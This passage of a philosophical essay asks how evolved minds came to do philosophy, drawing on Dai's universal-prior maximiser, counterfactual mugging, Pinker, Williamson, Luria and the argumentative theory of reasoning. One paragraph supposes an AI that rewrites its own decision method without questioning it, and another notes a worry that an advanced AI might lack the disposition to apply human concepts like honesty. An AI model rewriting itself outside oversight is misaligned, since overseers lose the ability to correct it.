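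He also described a betting game with a stream of 1s in which a 0 appears only in rounds with certain busy beaver numbers. If a bet on 0 pays well enough, the agent will bet on 0 in the wrong rounds, such as the one at twice the last busy beaver number, because a short program would put a 0 there. A human who had guessed the pattern would not make those bets. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because giving a one-in-a-billion probability to something impossible barely worsens the agent's predictions, as measured in bits. But the agent can still lose a lot of money if someone keeps offering it bets at a trillion to one. Another reader objected that the human in this game starts out knowing too much. Dai answered that the agent was supposed to match any computable reasoner, including one that starts with extra knowledge. Yudkowsky found it potentially convincing that a mind that reasoned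 in logic could make better decisions in such a world, though not better predictions of what it would observe.

The agent's blind spot is therefore much smaller than it first seemed, and humans probably have similar ones. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prediction method that a computer could carry out, a program can generate a sequence of bits that the method will never learn. At each step, the program works out which bit the method rates less likely and outputs that bit, or either one if the method rates them equally likely. If human reasoning is computable, there are sequences like this that no human would ever learn. The universal prior is exempt from the argument only because no computer can calculate it exactly, which also means that nobody could build Dai's agent and evolution could not have produced it.

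Part of the counterexample still holds. The agent can rely on the box for every practical purpose but can't consider whether it really solves the halting problem or only imitates a solution very well. No prediction we could check depends on the answer, so the agent has everything that natural selection could have rewarded. But it can't take an unusual theory seriously when the theory makes no practical difference, and many philosophical theories are like that.

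### A bet on a coin already tossed

Dai also wrote that the maximiser could not see that Bayesian updating is sometimes a mistake. When readers asked for an example, others mentioned a bet called *counterfactual mugging*. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts you would have paid on tails.

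Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that learns the coin has landed tails, and updates on this, gives heads a probability of zero. Paying would lose it $100 and gain it nothing, so it refuses. Because the predictor knows the agent would refuse, the agent would have received nothing on heads either.

The agent has not obviously misunderstood anything. It can calculate the $4,950 as easily as we can. If it had heard about the bet before the toss and wanted only money, it would have paid up to $4,950 for a device that forced it to hand over the $100 on tails. After the toss, it agrees with the people who pay about every probability and payoff, and disagrees only about whether the $10,000 it might have won still matters.

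Some of Dai's readers thought it clearly does, because an agent that doesn't update in the usual way can follow policies that an updating agent can't. Someone else asked what should happen if the agent had to accept its own destruction on tails, and the reward on heads were a hundred copies of it somewhere out of reach. Many people who would happily hand over $100 might hesitate at that. Like Newcomb's problem, the bet seems to be a case where intelligent people disagree about what rationality requires, and we wouldn't say that everyone who is wrong in such a dispute is unable to do philosophy.

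Another reader questioned whether an agent's choices can be wrong. If an agent loses money on bets about busy beaver numbers, perhaps it isn't trying to make money. Someone replied that this might excuse the agent's choices but not its beliefs, since an agent that loses because it expects the wrong thing has made a mistake whatever it wants. This reply works for the box example, where the agent may be wrong about a fact. It doesn't work for the coin bet, where the agent has no false beliefs, so the coin bet is the weaker of Dai's two examples.

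We learn more about an agent from what could change its mind than from its refusal to pay. A person who refuses at first can hear the argument about policies, think it over and decide to pay next time, even if the coin has already landed. The maximiser can change too, but only when the change has a high expected value by its present method. One reader described an AI that improves its method by rewriting itself, without ever asking whether the method was right. In Newcomb's problem, the rewritten AI takes only the closed box, but only if the predictor examines it after the rewrite. If she made her prediction earlier, the AI still takes both boxes, since nothing it does now can affect what she saw.

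### Counting minds

Even if the maximiser can't do philosophy, one exception doesn't tell us how common minds without that ability are. That depends on how we weight an infinite set of minds. If we list the whole numbers in their usual order, the share that are even approaches a half. If we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, the list still includes every number, but the share that are even approaches a third. In the same way, if there are infinitely many possible minds that can do philosophy and infinitely many that can't, we can list them so that philosophers make up 99 per cent of the total or 1 per cent.

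One option is to weight minds by simplicity, as the universal prior does, halving a mind's weight for each additional bit in its shortest program. This could count heavily against the near-universal explanation, because rigid maximisers are easy to describe. An exact maximiser of this kind isn't computable, but a program could approximate it by considering only hypotheses below a certain length and running each for a limited time. If the shortest program for a mind that can question its own methods were only 1,000 bits longer, the rigid mind would get about 10^301 times as much weight. The rigid mind, Dai's freak, would then be the normal case. But nobody knows how short a program for a philosopher could be, so the weighting might instead favour minds that can do philosophy.

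The result also depends on the programming language. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a sufficiently poor choice of universal machine can make the bound on the agent's errors arbitrarily large. For prediction, the choice usually matters little once there is plenty of data, because the evidence overrides the starting weights. But when we ask what fraction of minds can do philosophy, we have no stream of data to correct those weights. We could invent a language in which the shortest program produces Immanuel Kant, and he would then get most of the weight.

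The explanation looks better if we weight minds by how likely natural selection is to produce them. No brain has room for a list of all programs. One of Dai's readers pointed out that the genome has limited storage, and a complete built-in picture of the world would use a lot of it. Babies have to learn that things still exist when they are out of sight. A mind that has to learn its most basic concepts already has some of what it needs to replace them later. The same reader expected evolution to produce a mess of separate rules of thumb, and then something that tries to reconcile them. The reader thought philosophers were more or less doing this reconciling.

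Dai suspected that humans may have a single ability to philosophise which, with enough raw intelligence, can overcome every blind spot. Someone replied that many unrelated rules of thumb could work too, because there may be no subject on which they all fail together. Dai then asked what decides which rule is right when they disagree, and whether that should count as philosophical ability. The other person answered that nothing needs to decide, because some rules could have more influence than others. Either way, evolved minds would differ from the maximiser, whose beliefs all depend on one prior. But having many rules only helps if the mind notices when they conflict and tends to follow the better one.

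It's hard to check any of this against real cases because humans are the only species we know of that does philosophy. Chimpanzees and crows can solve difficult problems, so someone who believes the near-universal explanation has to say that they aren't intelligent enough for philosophy. Unless there is an independent way to decide how much intelligence is enough, this again makes the explanation true by definition.

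We could also weight minds by how often the training of artificial neural networks produces them. Ruthenis cites evidence that networks which engineers train separately tend to learn similar concepts. That is a good sign for the idea that different minds divide up the world in similar ways, but these are concepts that help with prediction, and many networks learn from human writing, so any philosophical skill they show may be a copy of ours. (Tests on AI systems have to allow for this.)

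Weighting minds by how likely natural selection is to produce them is the weighting that matters for the human case, and it favours the explanation most. But it only gives us reason to think that evolved minds are rarely as rigid as the maximiser. We would need a further argument to show that flexible minds usually make philosophical progress.

### Shared skills and shared conclusions

In 2018, a reader returned to Dai's essay after eight years and suggested that philosophical skills might be nearly universal even if our philosophical ideas are as specific to humans as our ethics. People like to find simple approximations to things, including their own decisions. Some are narrow, such as that chocolate is usually nice, and others are very general, such as that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you usually prefer A to C. The reader proposed that philosophy is our name for the most general ones.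 We can find such rules because we use the same capacity for wanting on many different things. A creature with the same urge to simplify but a different way of making decisions would find different rules, so it could be good at philosophy and still reach different conclusions from ours.

The rule against circular preferences does not seem specific to humans. Suppose a creature prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it has C, it will pay a coin to exchange it for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. It then has C again, but three fewer coins. Any creature with limited resources has some reason to avoid this, whatever it wants. The betting argument for the laws of probability would also work on any planet with people to bet with.

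Ethics is a more plausible case. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that at least some human philosophy is contingent, meaning that other rational beings might do it differently without making a mistake. He thinks one of the main things philosophers do is extend our concepts to unfamiliar cases. They begin with judgements about ordinary cases, look for a principle that fits them, and revise either the judgements or the principle when they conflict.

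Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values will disagree, but so might people who start with the same values and extend them differently. He doubts that there must be one correct way to extend them. We may still care a great deal about doing it our way, simply because it is ours, even though we couldn't say exactly what our way is. Teaching this sort of philosophy to an AI could be more like bringing it up in a particular culture than like teaching it mathematics.

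He doesn't think all difficult reasoning is like this. Different alien species would plausibly come to assess the safety of a new technology in similar ways, because the technology either is safe or isn't. He also suggests that a lot of philosophy extends ordinary clear thinking, using logic, attention to the facts and habits that have worked elsewhere, such as preferring simpler theories. We could expect other minds to share much of that. But he extends the doubt beyond ethics. When science changes our picture of the world, there may be no true answer about whether an old concept still applies. For example, a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is a bit like a living thing, but there may be no answer to whether it is really alive.

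Ruthenis and Carlsmith would therefore draw different conclusions from a lasting disagreement. Ruthenis thinks that when researchers can't agree on the right concepts for a subject, as in psychology, this is a sign that nobody has found them yet. If Carlsmith is right, there may sometimes be no right concepts to find. Dai took a third position in a comment on Carlsmith's essay, writing that much of human philosophy, including our ways of doing it, has to be wrong, given how much people disagree. This follows only if they are trying to answer the same question and it has a single answer, which Carlsmith doubts.

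In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, one reader argued that slightly different ways of reflecting on ethics could lead to very different results. It might matter whether you read world history or Eastern philosophy first, because each thing you learn affects how you understand the next. The reader also compared reflection to finding the prime factors of a very large number, where you can follow the best method you know for a hundred years and still miss one. Someone replied that a number has the same prime factors however you look for them, but on some views of ethics the only answer is the one your reflection produces. Two competent people who finish factorising the same number will agree, but they may both finish reflecting on how to treat pigs and still disagree.

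The near-universal explanation requires only that the skills be common among intelligent minds, so it could be true even if alien philosophers disagreed with us about pigs. But the cases where other minds would agree with us are the important ones for explaining why humans have made progress, because there we can say what the progress was towards. Probability theory is probably one of these cases, and it is also the clearest example of human progress.

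### Ability and inclination

A mind might be able to do philosophy but not want to. Ruthenis mentions researchers who invent important new concepts in their own fields but are hopeless at philosophy in general, and thinks they could probably learn it if they were interested. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes ability from disposition in AIs. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to know how humans would extend their idea of honesty to an unfamiliar situation, but worries more about whether it would be disposed to extend the idea that way itself.

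This makes it harder to say what is wrong with Dai's maximiser. If someone rewarded it with whatever it values, it could write an excellent essay on the defects of the universal prior, because it can predict what a good human philosopher would write. It would then go on using the prior, since it can produce philosophical arguments but can't change its methods because of them. This fits Dai's own description, in which a utility maximiser wouldn't try to answer questions about what one ought to do, and no answer of ours would persuade it.

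If producing philosophical arguments counts as doing philosophy, then even the maximiser can do it, and the explanation that nearly all intelligent minds can do philosophy no longer has its standard exception. But that skill need not lead to progress, since a mind could write brilliant criticism of its own beliefs without changing any of them. The explanation is only interesting if it means nearly all intelligent minds can be persuaded by good arguments about how to think.

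Humans meet this stronger standard only some of the time. One of Dai's readers gave the example of devout Catholics who were convinced that even wondering whether God exists would send them to hell. They were as intelligent as anyone else, but one of their beliefs gave them a strong reason never to examine it. The reader added that every community has cherished beliefs it refuses to question, sometimes for good reasons.

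Natural selection could easily have produced minds that were able to do philosophy but had little inclination to do it. A forager who spent the afternoon wondering whether tomorrow would resemble today would bring home less food than one who assumed it would. So even if intelligence brings the ability, we still need to explain why some people have used it on questions with no practical answer. Humans had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone left a written record of doing philosophy, and another intelligent species might never have started.

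## The view that philosophy reuses practical abilities

Dai's second explanation is that philosophical ability was a side effect of something else that selection favoured. Chauncey Wright had given Wallace much the same answer in 1870, with language as the useful ability, but left it unclear how people got from naming things to thinking about infinity. In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) explains this in two steps. People first evolved to live by knowledge and cooperation. They then used metaphor to apply the same ways of thinking to subjects that had nothing to do with getting food.

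### Living by knowledge

Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, and selection favours organisms that are hard to eat. Antelopes evolve speed and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences, but only over many generations. People can invent a trap, or learn to soak the poison out of a root, within a lifetime, which is too fast for the animal or plant to evolve a new defence. Pinker calls this way of life the "cognitive niche", a term he takes from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore.

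One of his examples is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in burrows that can run for many yards. A cloud of insects at an entrance shows that a burrow is in use. The hunters fan smoke into it, seal the other exits when smoke comes out of them, and put their ears to the ground to hear where the animal is moving. Once, after they had dug several holes and found nothing, one man tied a knot in the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow as far as it would go and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. He then laid the vine on the ground along the line of the burrow, and they found the armadillo on the first try.

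Hunting of this sort takes years to learn. Pinker cites data on hunter-gatherers showing that men eat more than they bring home until they are 18, and that their output doesn't peak until they are 32. People can also share what they have learned without losing it, as when one person teaches another to fish. Pinker thinks this made knowledge ideal to trade once people had language, and that intelligence, language and cooperation therefore evolved together, each making the others more useful.

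This helps with Darwin's problem of the man who invents a better snare but gains nothing because his neighbours copy it. He does gain if he can teach people in return for meat or help. The solution works better for inventions that are hard to copy. Anyone can copy a snare by looking at it, but it's hard to work out how to prepare a poison without being told.

This explains why people are good at thinking about objects, forces, places, animals and each other, but not yet how they can do philosophy.

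### From pushing to proving

Pinker first reduces the problem by arguing that most people, in most times and places, haven't been very good at abstract thought. Without training, they think about motion roughly as medieval scholars did, as if a moving object carried a force that gradually ran out, and they think of the mind as separate from the body. But a few people invented modern science, and almost anyone can learn some of it, so people must have had the ability to think scientifically.

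Pinker's explanation is that we reuse our ideas about space and force for other subjects. We say that a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, but also that a traffic light goes from green to red and that a meeting goes from three o'clock to four. Similarly, we say that Rose forced a door to open, forced Sadie to leave, or forced herself to leave. Pinker calls this *metaphorical abstraction*. It is useful because some inferences still hold when the subject changes. If a ball moved from the table to the floor, it is on the floor now and wasn't before. Likewise, if Michael gave a book to Lisa, it is hers now and wasn't before. And if Michael forced Lisa to be polite, she wouldn't have been polite otherwise, just as the door would have stayed shut if Rose hadn't pushed it. Pinker thinks that scientific reasoning consists largely of two such ideas, that a thing has one of several possible values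 and that something causes the value to change. People can combine these ideas without limit, as they combine words in sentences.

Pinker offers three reasons to think that these expressions aren't just old phrases that people learn without noticing the metaphor. Young children invent metaphors that they can't have heard from adults, as when one asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?" In experiments, thinking about space interferes with thinking about time and possession. And one event can remind us of another that resembles it only in structure. For example, a man whose barber won't cut his hair short enough may remember that his wife won't cook his steak long enough. This is good evidence that people easily connect abstract ideas with concrete ones, but weaker evidence that the connection made abstract thought possible, because people who already had abstract ideas might still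 find it natural to talk about them in concrete terms.

The account could apply to the idea of necessity. Hunters who have sealed every exit from a burrow know that the armadillo has to stay inside. They can apply the same idea to people, since Sadie has to leave if Rose has threatened her and she has no other option. The English "may" comes from an old verb for having the power to do something, and "might" is still a noun for strength. It is a short step to saying that the premises of an argument force us to accept its conclusion. The comparison is quite exact, because a valid argument has no way for its premises to be true and its conclusion false, just as the sealed burrow has no way for the armadillo to leave.

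But philosophers had to drop part of the original idea. Something has to hold a trapped armadillo in, and a strong enough one can dig its way out. Strength doesn't help anyone avoid the conclusion of a valid argument, and nothing has to hold three and three together to make them equal six. It is harder to know what to drop from the idea of a cause. David Hume argued that we never observe a cause forcing its effect to happen, only one kind of event regularly following another. Philosophers still disagree about whether he removed a misleading part of the metaphor or the main thing that makes something a cause. A metaphor can give us an idea and inferences to go with it, but we need some other way to find out which inferences are good.

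### What the genes show

Pinker proposed a genetic test of the first step. If selection produced human intelligence, language and social life, then genes that mainly affect these traits should show signs of selection. One sign is an unusually high ratio of mutations that change the protein a gene makes to mutations that don't. He thought two genes already provided such evidence. People with a damaged copy of *FOXP2* have trouble with speech and grammar, and the normal human version makes a slightly different protein from the great ape version. Damage to *ASPM* causes an abnormally small brain, and this gene also seemed to have changed under selection since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

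The case for *FOXP2* has weakened since then. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues found no sign of recent selection on the gene in a more diverse sample of people. Selection may still have favoured the changes to the protein in some earlier ancestor. But geneticists reported in 2007 that Neanderthals had the same changes, so they can't explain anything that only our species does.

In *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits*, Libedinsky, Wei and colleagues (2025) estimated when 33,621 genetic variants associated with human traits first appeared. Variants associated with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were typically about 500,000 years old, and those associated with the shape of the cortex were about 300,000 years old. Both figures are lower than chance would predict. This fits the idea that human intelligence kept evolving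 until fairly recently, but a variant's age doesn't tell us whether it spread because it was useful. A more basic problem is that these variants explain why living people differ, whereas the changes Pinker is interested in are mostly ones that everybody now has.

*Identification of genes involved in the evolution of human intelligence* (2020) comes closer to the test he wanted. It starts with 549 genes from regions associated with differences in intelligence among living people, then looks for places where the human versions differ from those of great apes. Some of those differences could still have spread by drift.

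None of this could confirm the second step. Pinker thinks metaphorical abstraction evolved because it let people use one way of reasoning in many practical areas, so it might have left some trace in our genes. But philosophy came too late for its use there to have left one.

### New work for old parts of the brain

Brigham objects that Pinker's account has too little evidence and may be a "just-so story", a plausible but untestable explanation of how a trait evolved. Brigham looks for better evidence in *neural reuse*, the idea that brain regions that evolved for one task also take part in others.

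The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson developed a version of this idea called the massive redeployment hypothesis. He thinks each small circuit performs one simple operation that many different tasks use. *The relation between finger gnosis and mathematical ability* compares this to the way programmers build new software from components written for other purposes. The paper applies the hypothesis to the odd fact that people who are good at telling, without looking, which of their fingers someone has touched also tend to be good at mathematics. Perhaps keeping track of fingers and keeping track of numbers both depend on the same operation.

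The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's theory of *neuronal recycling* is about skills too new to have evolved. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, but readers of every language use the same patch of visual cortex, on the lower left side of the brain, to recognise words. Dehaene proposed that learning to read takes over circuits that would otherwise recognise things like faces and objects. According to *From Action to Cognition* (2021), faces activate this area and its counterpart on the right about equally in people who can't read, but activate the right side more in people who can. That is what we would expect if reading had taken over some of the circuits on the left that responded to faces.

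People who can read differ from people who can't in many other ways, so Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues ran a randomised trial, reported in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (2024). They gave five-year-olds 30 hours of lessons over two weeks. Half learned letters and their sounds, and the other half worked on spoken language without seeing any text. Before and after the lessons, the children looked at words, faces and cars while the researchers recorded the magnetic fields from the children's brains.

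In the region where adults recognise words, the response to words compared with cars changed differently in the two groups (p = 0.002), mainly because the children who had worked on spoken language responded less to words than before. The children who had learned letters responded slightly more, but that increase could easily have been chance. There was also no sign that words were displacing anything. Among the children who learned letters, those whose response to words grew most also tended to be those whose response to faces grew most (a correlation of +0.48), whereas Dehaene's theory predicts the opposite.

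Two weeks may have been too short. In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each as they learned to read. Words came to activate cortex that had responded weakly to pictures of tools, and that cortex kept responding to tools. So learning to read probably reuses older visual circuits, but it may use spare capacity more than it displaces existing functions.

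Reading is the best evidence we have that people can become fluent at something their ancestors never did. But people could change the shapes of letters that were hard to recognise, and over the centuries they made scripts that suit human eyes and brains. Philosophy doesn't allow this, because we can't change the truth about time or free will to make it easier to recognise.

Brigham's own argument is about logic and mathematics. If these depend on brain regions that evolved for perception and movement, then our logical and mathematical abilities are products of evolution too, although Brigham doesn't claim that natural selection alone can explain them. This is a fair answer to Wallace, but it gives us no reason to expect true beliefs, because the same argument would work for astrology, which astrologers think about with the same brain regions.

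### What would have happened

In *Philosophical Knowledge and Knowledge of Counterfactuals*, Timothy Williamson (2007) does try to explain how we get true beliefs. He says that humans "evolved under no pressure to do philosophy", and that skill in debate probably helped people attract mates no more in the Stone Age than it does today. We should therefore expect philosophers to use the same abilities as everyone else, perhaps with more training. His main example is our knowledge of what is possible and what is necessary, which seems hard to get by ordinary means. I can see that my sofa is red, but I can't see that it could have been green, or that it couldn't have been red without having a colour.

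He starts with an everyday example. You are in the mountains and see a rock slide into a bush. You wonder where it would have gone if the bush hadn't been there, picture it bouncing down the slope, and conclude that it would have ended up in the lake. You could have imagined it flying into the air, but you didn't because you know how rocks behave. People need to know what would have happened in other circumstances to learn from their mistakes, since they have to recognize that things would have gone better if they had acted differently.

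Williamson then shows that we can define necessity in terms of such judgements:

A is necessary if and only if, were A false, a contradiction would be true.

He derives this from two principles. The first is that if one thing couldn't be true without another, then if the first were true, the second would be too. Suppose A is necessary. Then A can't be false at all, so it can't be false without a contradiction being true. By the first principle, if A were false, a contradiction would be true. The second principle is that if something possible were true, anything that would then be true is also possible. Now suppose that if A were false, a contradiction would be true. If A could be false, a contradiction would be possible, which it isn't. So A can't be false, which means it is necessary.

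To find out whether something is possible, we can therefore suppose that it is true and see whether we run into a contradiction. I can suppose that my sofa is green without contradicting myself, but if I suppose that it is red and has no colour, I reach a contradiction almost immediately. Anyone who can work out where the rock would have gone already has the ability this requires. Williamson compares this to logic, where people who can draw conclusions from facts about their surroundings can also prove logical truths from no facts, and a brain would need extra machinery to stop them.

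This is probably the best worked-out example of how a practical ability could produce a philosophical one. It also gives a reason to expect some true answers, because someone who was very bad at judging what would have happened would keep making the same mistakes. But that reason gets weaker as the questions become less practical. For more than three centuries, mathematicians could suppose that Fermat's last theorem had a counterexample without reaching a contradiction, even though a counterexample was impossible.

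We also have to know which facts to keep the same. Williamson says that if we know chemistry, we can't coherently suppose that gold has a different atomic number, because we ordinarily hold a substance's basic nature fixed when we judge such things. Critics doubt that we always hold such facts fixed. Many philosophers think that nobody could have had different parents, yet people happily wonder what they would have been like if they had been born to someone else.

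Williamson accepts that we are likely to be more reliable about situations close to real life than about strange ones. Some of the most disputed arguments in philosophy depend on judgements about very strange situations, such as whether a creature could be physically identical to a human being but have no conscious experience. In the 2009 survey of philosophers, 23 per cent thought such a creature was possible, 36 per cent thought it was conceivable but impossible, and 16 per cent thought it was not conceivable.

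### Philosophy as one more science

In a short magazine article on the same theme, Williamson says that philosophers exaggerate how special their subject is. He thinks philosophical knowledge grows when people apply "quite ordinary human cognitive skills" with extraordinary persistence. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* explains that, on this view, philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, so theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. Philosophy also advances, on this view, through small contributions by thousands of people, some of them mediocre, rather than through visionary leaps.

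If this view is right, Dai's puzzle is not specific to philosophy. Whatever explains how the descendants of foragers could do theoretical physics would also explain how they could do philosophy. The astronomy parody also gave us a reason to ask about abstract thought in general.

Dai disagrees. In a 2023 comment quoted in the essay, he says that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that their methods don't look very similar. One reader of the essay added that we have set theory as a formal account of mathematics and the universal prior as a rough one of science, but nothing like them for philosophy. The reader found it odd that philosophy, if it is a science, should be so poorly understood.

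I think the reader has found a real difference, though it may be one of degree. People did physics successfully for a long time before anyone had a good theory of scientific method, so philosophers could also be using ordinary methods that nobody has managed to describe. Philosophy's uneven record is harder for Williamson to explain. If philosophers use the same abilities as physicists and work just as persistently, we need to know why they have agreed on so much less. The most likely answer is that their questions take them further from the cases where those abilities are reliable, which is a large exception to the claim that philosophy is like other fields.

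### A larger capacity

Pinker and Williamson explain philosophy through particular abilities, such as thinking about force or judging what would have happened if things had been different. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, think there may have been no special ability of this kind. They criticise "silver bullet" theories, which trace human intelligence to one thing, such as grammar or understanding other minds. They argue instead that humans can store more information than other primates and pass it between mental systems faster.

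Their evidence is that humans do better than other primates even at tasks unrelated to language or social life. In one task, the subject sees three wooden objects and must tip over the odd one out to find food. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to get it right 90 per cent of the time, and chimpanzees took 2,208. Children aged three to five needed about 203 trials, and six-year-olds about 96.

Having more memory can also give a learner a new kind of ability. The sequence *abbabbabb* follows a simple rule, "repeat *abb*", but you need to remember a fair amount of the sequence to notice the rule. Cantlon and Piantadosi looked at the shortest rule that would produce each possible sequence. For very short sequences, no rule is shorter than the sequence itself, so there is no pattern to discover. They concluded that a learner who could remember fewer than four or five items would find hardly any patterns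 in the world, however clever it was otherwise.

The same might be true of Pinker's metaphors. To see that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, you have to compare two relations among four things. Very young children usually fail at tasks like this unless someone gives them a word for the relation, and chimpanzees do better once they have learned a token for it. If metaphor needs only enough capacity, and perhaps some symbols, any sufficiently intelligent animal should be able to use it. The side-effect explanation would then be hard to distinguish from the view that nearly all intelligent minds can do philosophy.

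These comparisons aren't entirely fair to the chimpanzees. By the time a child is three, people have spent years talking to her and showing her things, and she has probably met many puzzles made up by adults. Cantlon and Piantadosi agree that instruction is part of the difference. They also describe chimpanzees who practised for a year at remembering where numerals had flashed on a screen. These chimpanzees then did about as well as people when there were five numerals, but not when there were six.

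Greater capacity seems necessary for philosophy, since nobody can evaluate an argument without keeping its premises in mind. But it should help about equally with every subject, so it can't explain why people have done so much better with probability than with free will. It also can't explain why people with the same brains wrote no philosophy for tens of thousands of years.

### What schooling adds

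In 1931 and 1932, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, many of whom couldn't read. He told them that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He asked what colour bears on Novaya Zemlya were. One man answered that he had only seen a black bear and didn't talk about things he hadn't seen. Villagers without schooling did much better when the question was about something familiar, such as where cotton grows. Young people who had worked on collective farms and had only a year or two of schooling got nearly all the questions right.

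The American psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found something similar in Liberia. Kpelle villagers who hadn't been to school did only a little better than chance on this sort of problem, and two or three years of school made a large difference. One villager was told that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer. He wouldn't say whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man, because he had never met him. His refusal was itself decent reasoning, since it followed from two premises: he could answer only about people he knew, and he didn't know Mr Smith.

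Schoolchildren also learn to read, so the difference might have come from literacy. Scribner and Cole separated the two among the Vai, another Liberian people, who have their own script and usually learn it from friends or relatives. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), they reported that knowing the Vai script made little difference to how well people did on logic problems. Going to an English-language school did help, especially with explaining the answers.

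There are good reasons to be careful with these results. Luria wanted to show that schools and collective farms were transforming how peasants thought, and he was working during Stalin's forced collectivisation, when it must have been risky to tell strangers things you didn't know for certain. Nobody assigned people to schools at random in either country. In 2005, Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris found that Brazilian adults with no schooling could reason well from unfamiliar premises if the researchers said they were about a distant planet. Evidently these adults could already draw the inferences, but needed to know that they were supposed to accept the premises for the sake of argument.

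This fits well with what we know about foragers. The !Xõ hunters had no schools, but they constantly inferred where an animal must have gone from where it couldn't have gone. School seems to teach people to reason the same way from premises they have no reason to believe and no interest in. Philosophy is very hard without this skill. Newcomb's problem, for example, requires reasoning about an imaginary situation, so someone who refuses to discuss Mr Smith without meeting him won't get far with it.

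Evolution may therefore have given people a capacity that they could use on philosophical questions only after their culture had trained it. This would explain the long delay between the first modern brains and the first written philosophy. It leaves open how anyone started, because the first philosophers had to invent the habits that schools later taught.

### Good metaphors and bad ones

All these accounts help explain why people can think about abstract questions, but they do much less to explain why people's judgements about those questions would be reliable, which is part of Dai's puzzle.

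The idea that time flows comes from the same place as our other metaphors, and philosophers disagree about it. A river flows past its banks at a certain speed, so if time flows, we should be able to ask how fast. The only answer seems to be one second per second, which many philosophers think isn't a speed at all. They conclude that the metaphor is a mistake. Others think it expresses, a little clumsily, the most important fact about time. Pinker's account explains equally well how both sides came to have their ideas, whichever is right.

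Pascal was also extending a familiar idea to a new subject when he treated an even chance of winning 32 coins as equivalent to having 16 coins. He could tell that the extension was good because it gave the same answers as Fermat's counting. The practical abilities that philosophers reuse were reliable partly because people kept discovering their mistakes, but when philosophers apply those abilities to a new subject, they may have no similar way to discover mistakes.

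Selection might have made up for this by giving people a general skill at telling good reasons from bad ones. Hunting would have rewarded that skill to some extent, and so would living among people who want you to believe things. Most people find it much easier to see what is wrong with someone else's metaphor than with their own.

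## The view that philosophy grew out of arguing

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and to decide when to let them persuade us. They think this is why we judge other people's reasons better than our own. Philosophy would then be a by-product of arguing. One of Dai's first readers similarly thought that people whom selection had shaped to tell stories and win political arguments should be able to do philosophy, though not very well.

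Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" to mean finding and weighing reasons for a conclusion, which is much narrower than thinking. People can tell how far away a door is, or that a friend is upset, without considering any reasons.

### Why speakers give reasons and listeners check them

The theory starts from the problem of what keeps communication honest. Animals continue to communicate only if both sender and receiver benefit, because receivers who kept losing out would stop paying attention. Some signals are hard to fake. For example, a weak stag can't grow large antlers, and nobody can falsely say "I am not mute". But most of what people tell each other has no such guarantee of honesty, and a speaker can often gain by lying.

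Listeners therefore need what Mercier and Sperber call *epistemic vigilance*. They consider whether the speaker is competent and means well, which children begin to do at about three, and they compare what they hear with what they already believe. But a listener who rejected every surprising claim from anyone she didn't fully trust would miss a lot of useful information. The speaker can persuade her anyway by starting from things she already accepts, or will take on trust, and showing her that they support his claim. In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin just tells her to take line B, she may ignore him. If he says that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans.

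A made-up example shows why checking reasons helps. Suppose half the surprising things your neighbours tell you are true. Believing a true one gains you ten meals, and believing a false one loses you ten. You break even on average whether you believe everything or nothing. But if asking for reasons leads you to accept 80 per cent of the true claims and only 30 per cent of the false ones, you gain an average of 2.5 meals per claim. Honest speakers gain too, since they can convince people who would otherwise have ignored them.

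From this, Mercier and Sperber predict that people will treat their own arguments and other people's very differently. Someone who wants to persuade you has no use for arguments for your side, so he should mostly look for arguments for his own. He should also be lazy about it, because waiting to hear your objection is less work than preparing for every possible one. If Martin wants to rent a flat in Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter, Sarah might object that hers would be longer, that it would take her through a rough area, or that she has had the worse commute for years. Sarah should be demanding, because a bad argument could mislead her, but she should also recognise a good one even when she dislikes its conclusion.

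The theory also offers an explanation of how people got from practical subjects to abstract ones. Mercier and Sperber think we ultimately judge arguments by intuition. When Descartes says "I think, therefore I am", most people can see at once that the reason supports the conclusion, although philosophers still disagree about why. We use this kind of intuition only to judge how well reasons support a conclusion, but the reasons can be about anything. People who evolved to judge arguments about where an antelope went could therefore also judge arguments about infinity.

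Mercier and Sperber accept that archaeologists can find little evidence of prehistoric arguments. Anthropologists have often seen people argue in small-scale societies, as the !Xõ hunters did over tracks, but most of the evidence comes from experiments on living people.

### Alone and in groups

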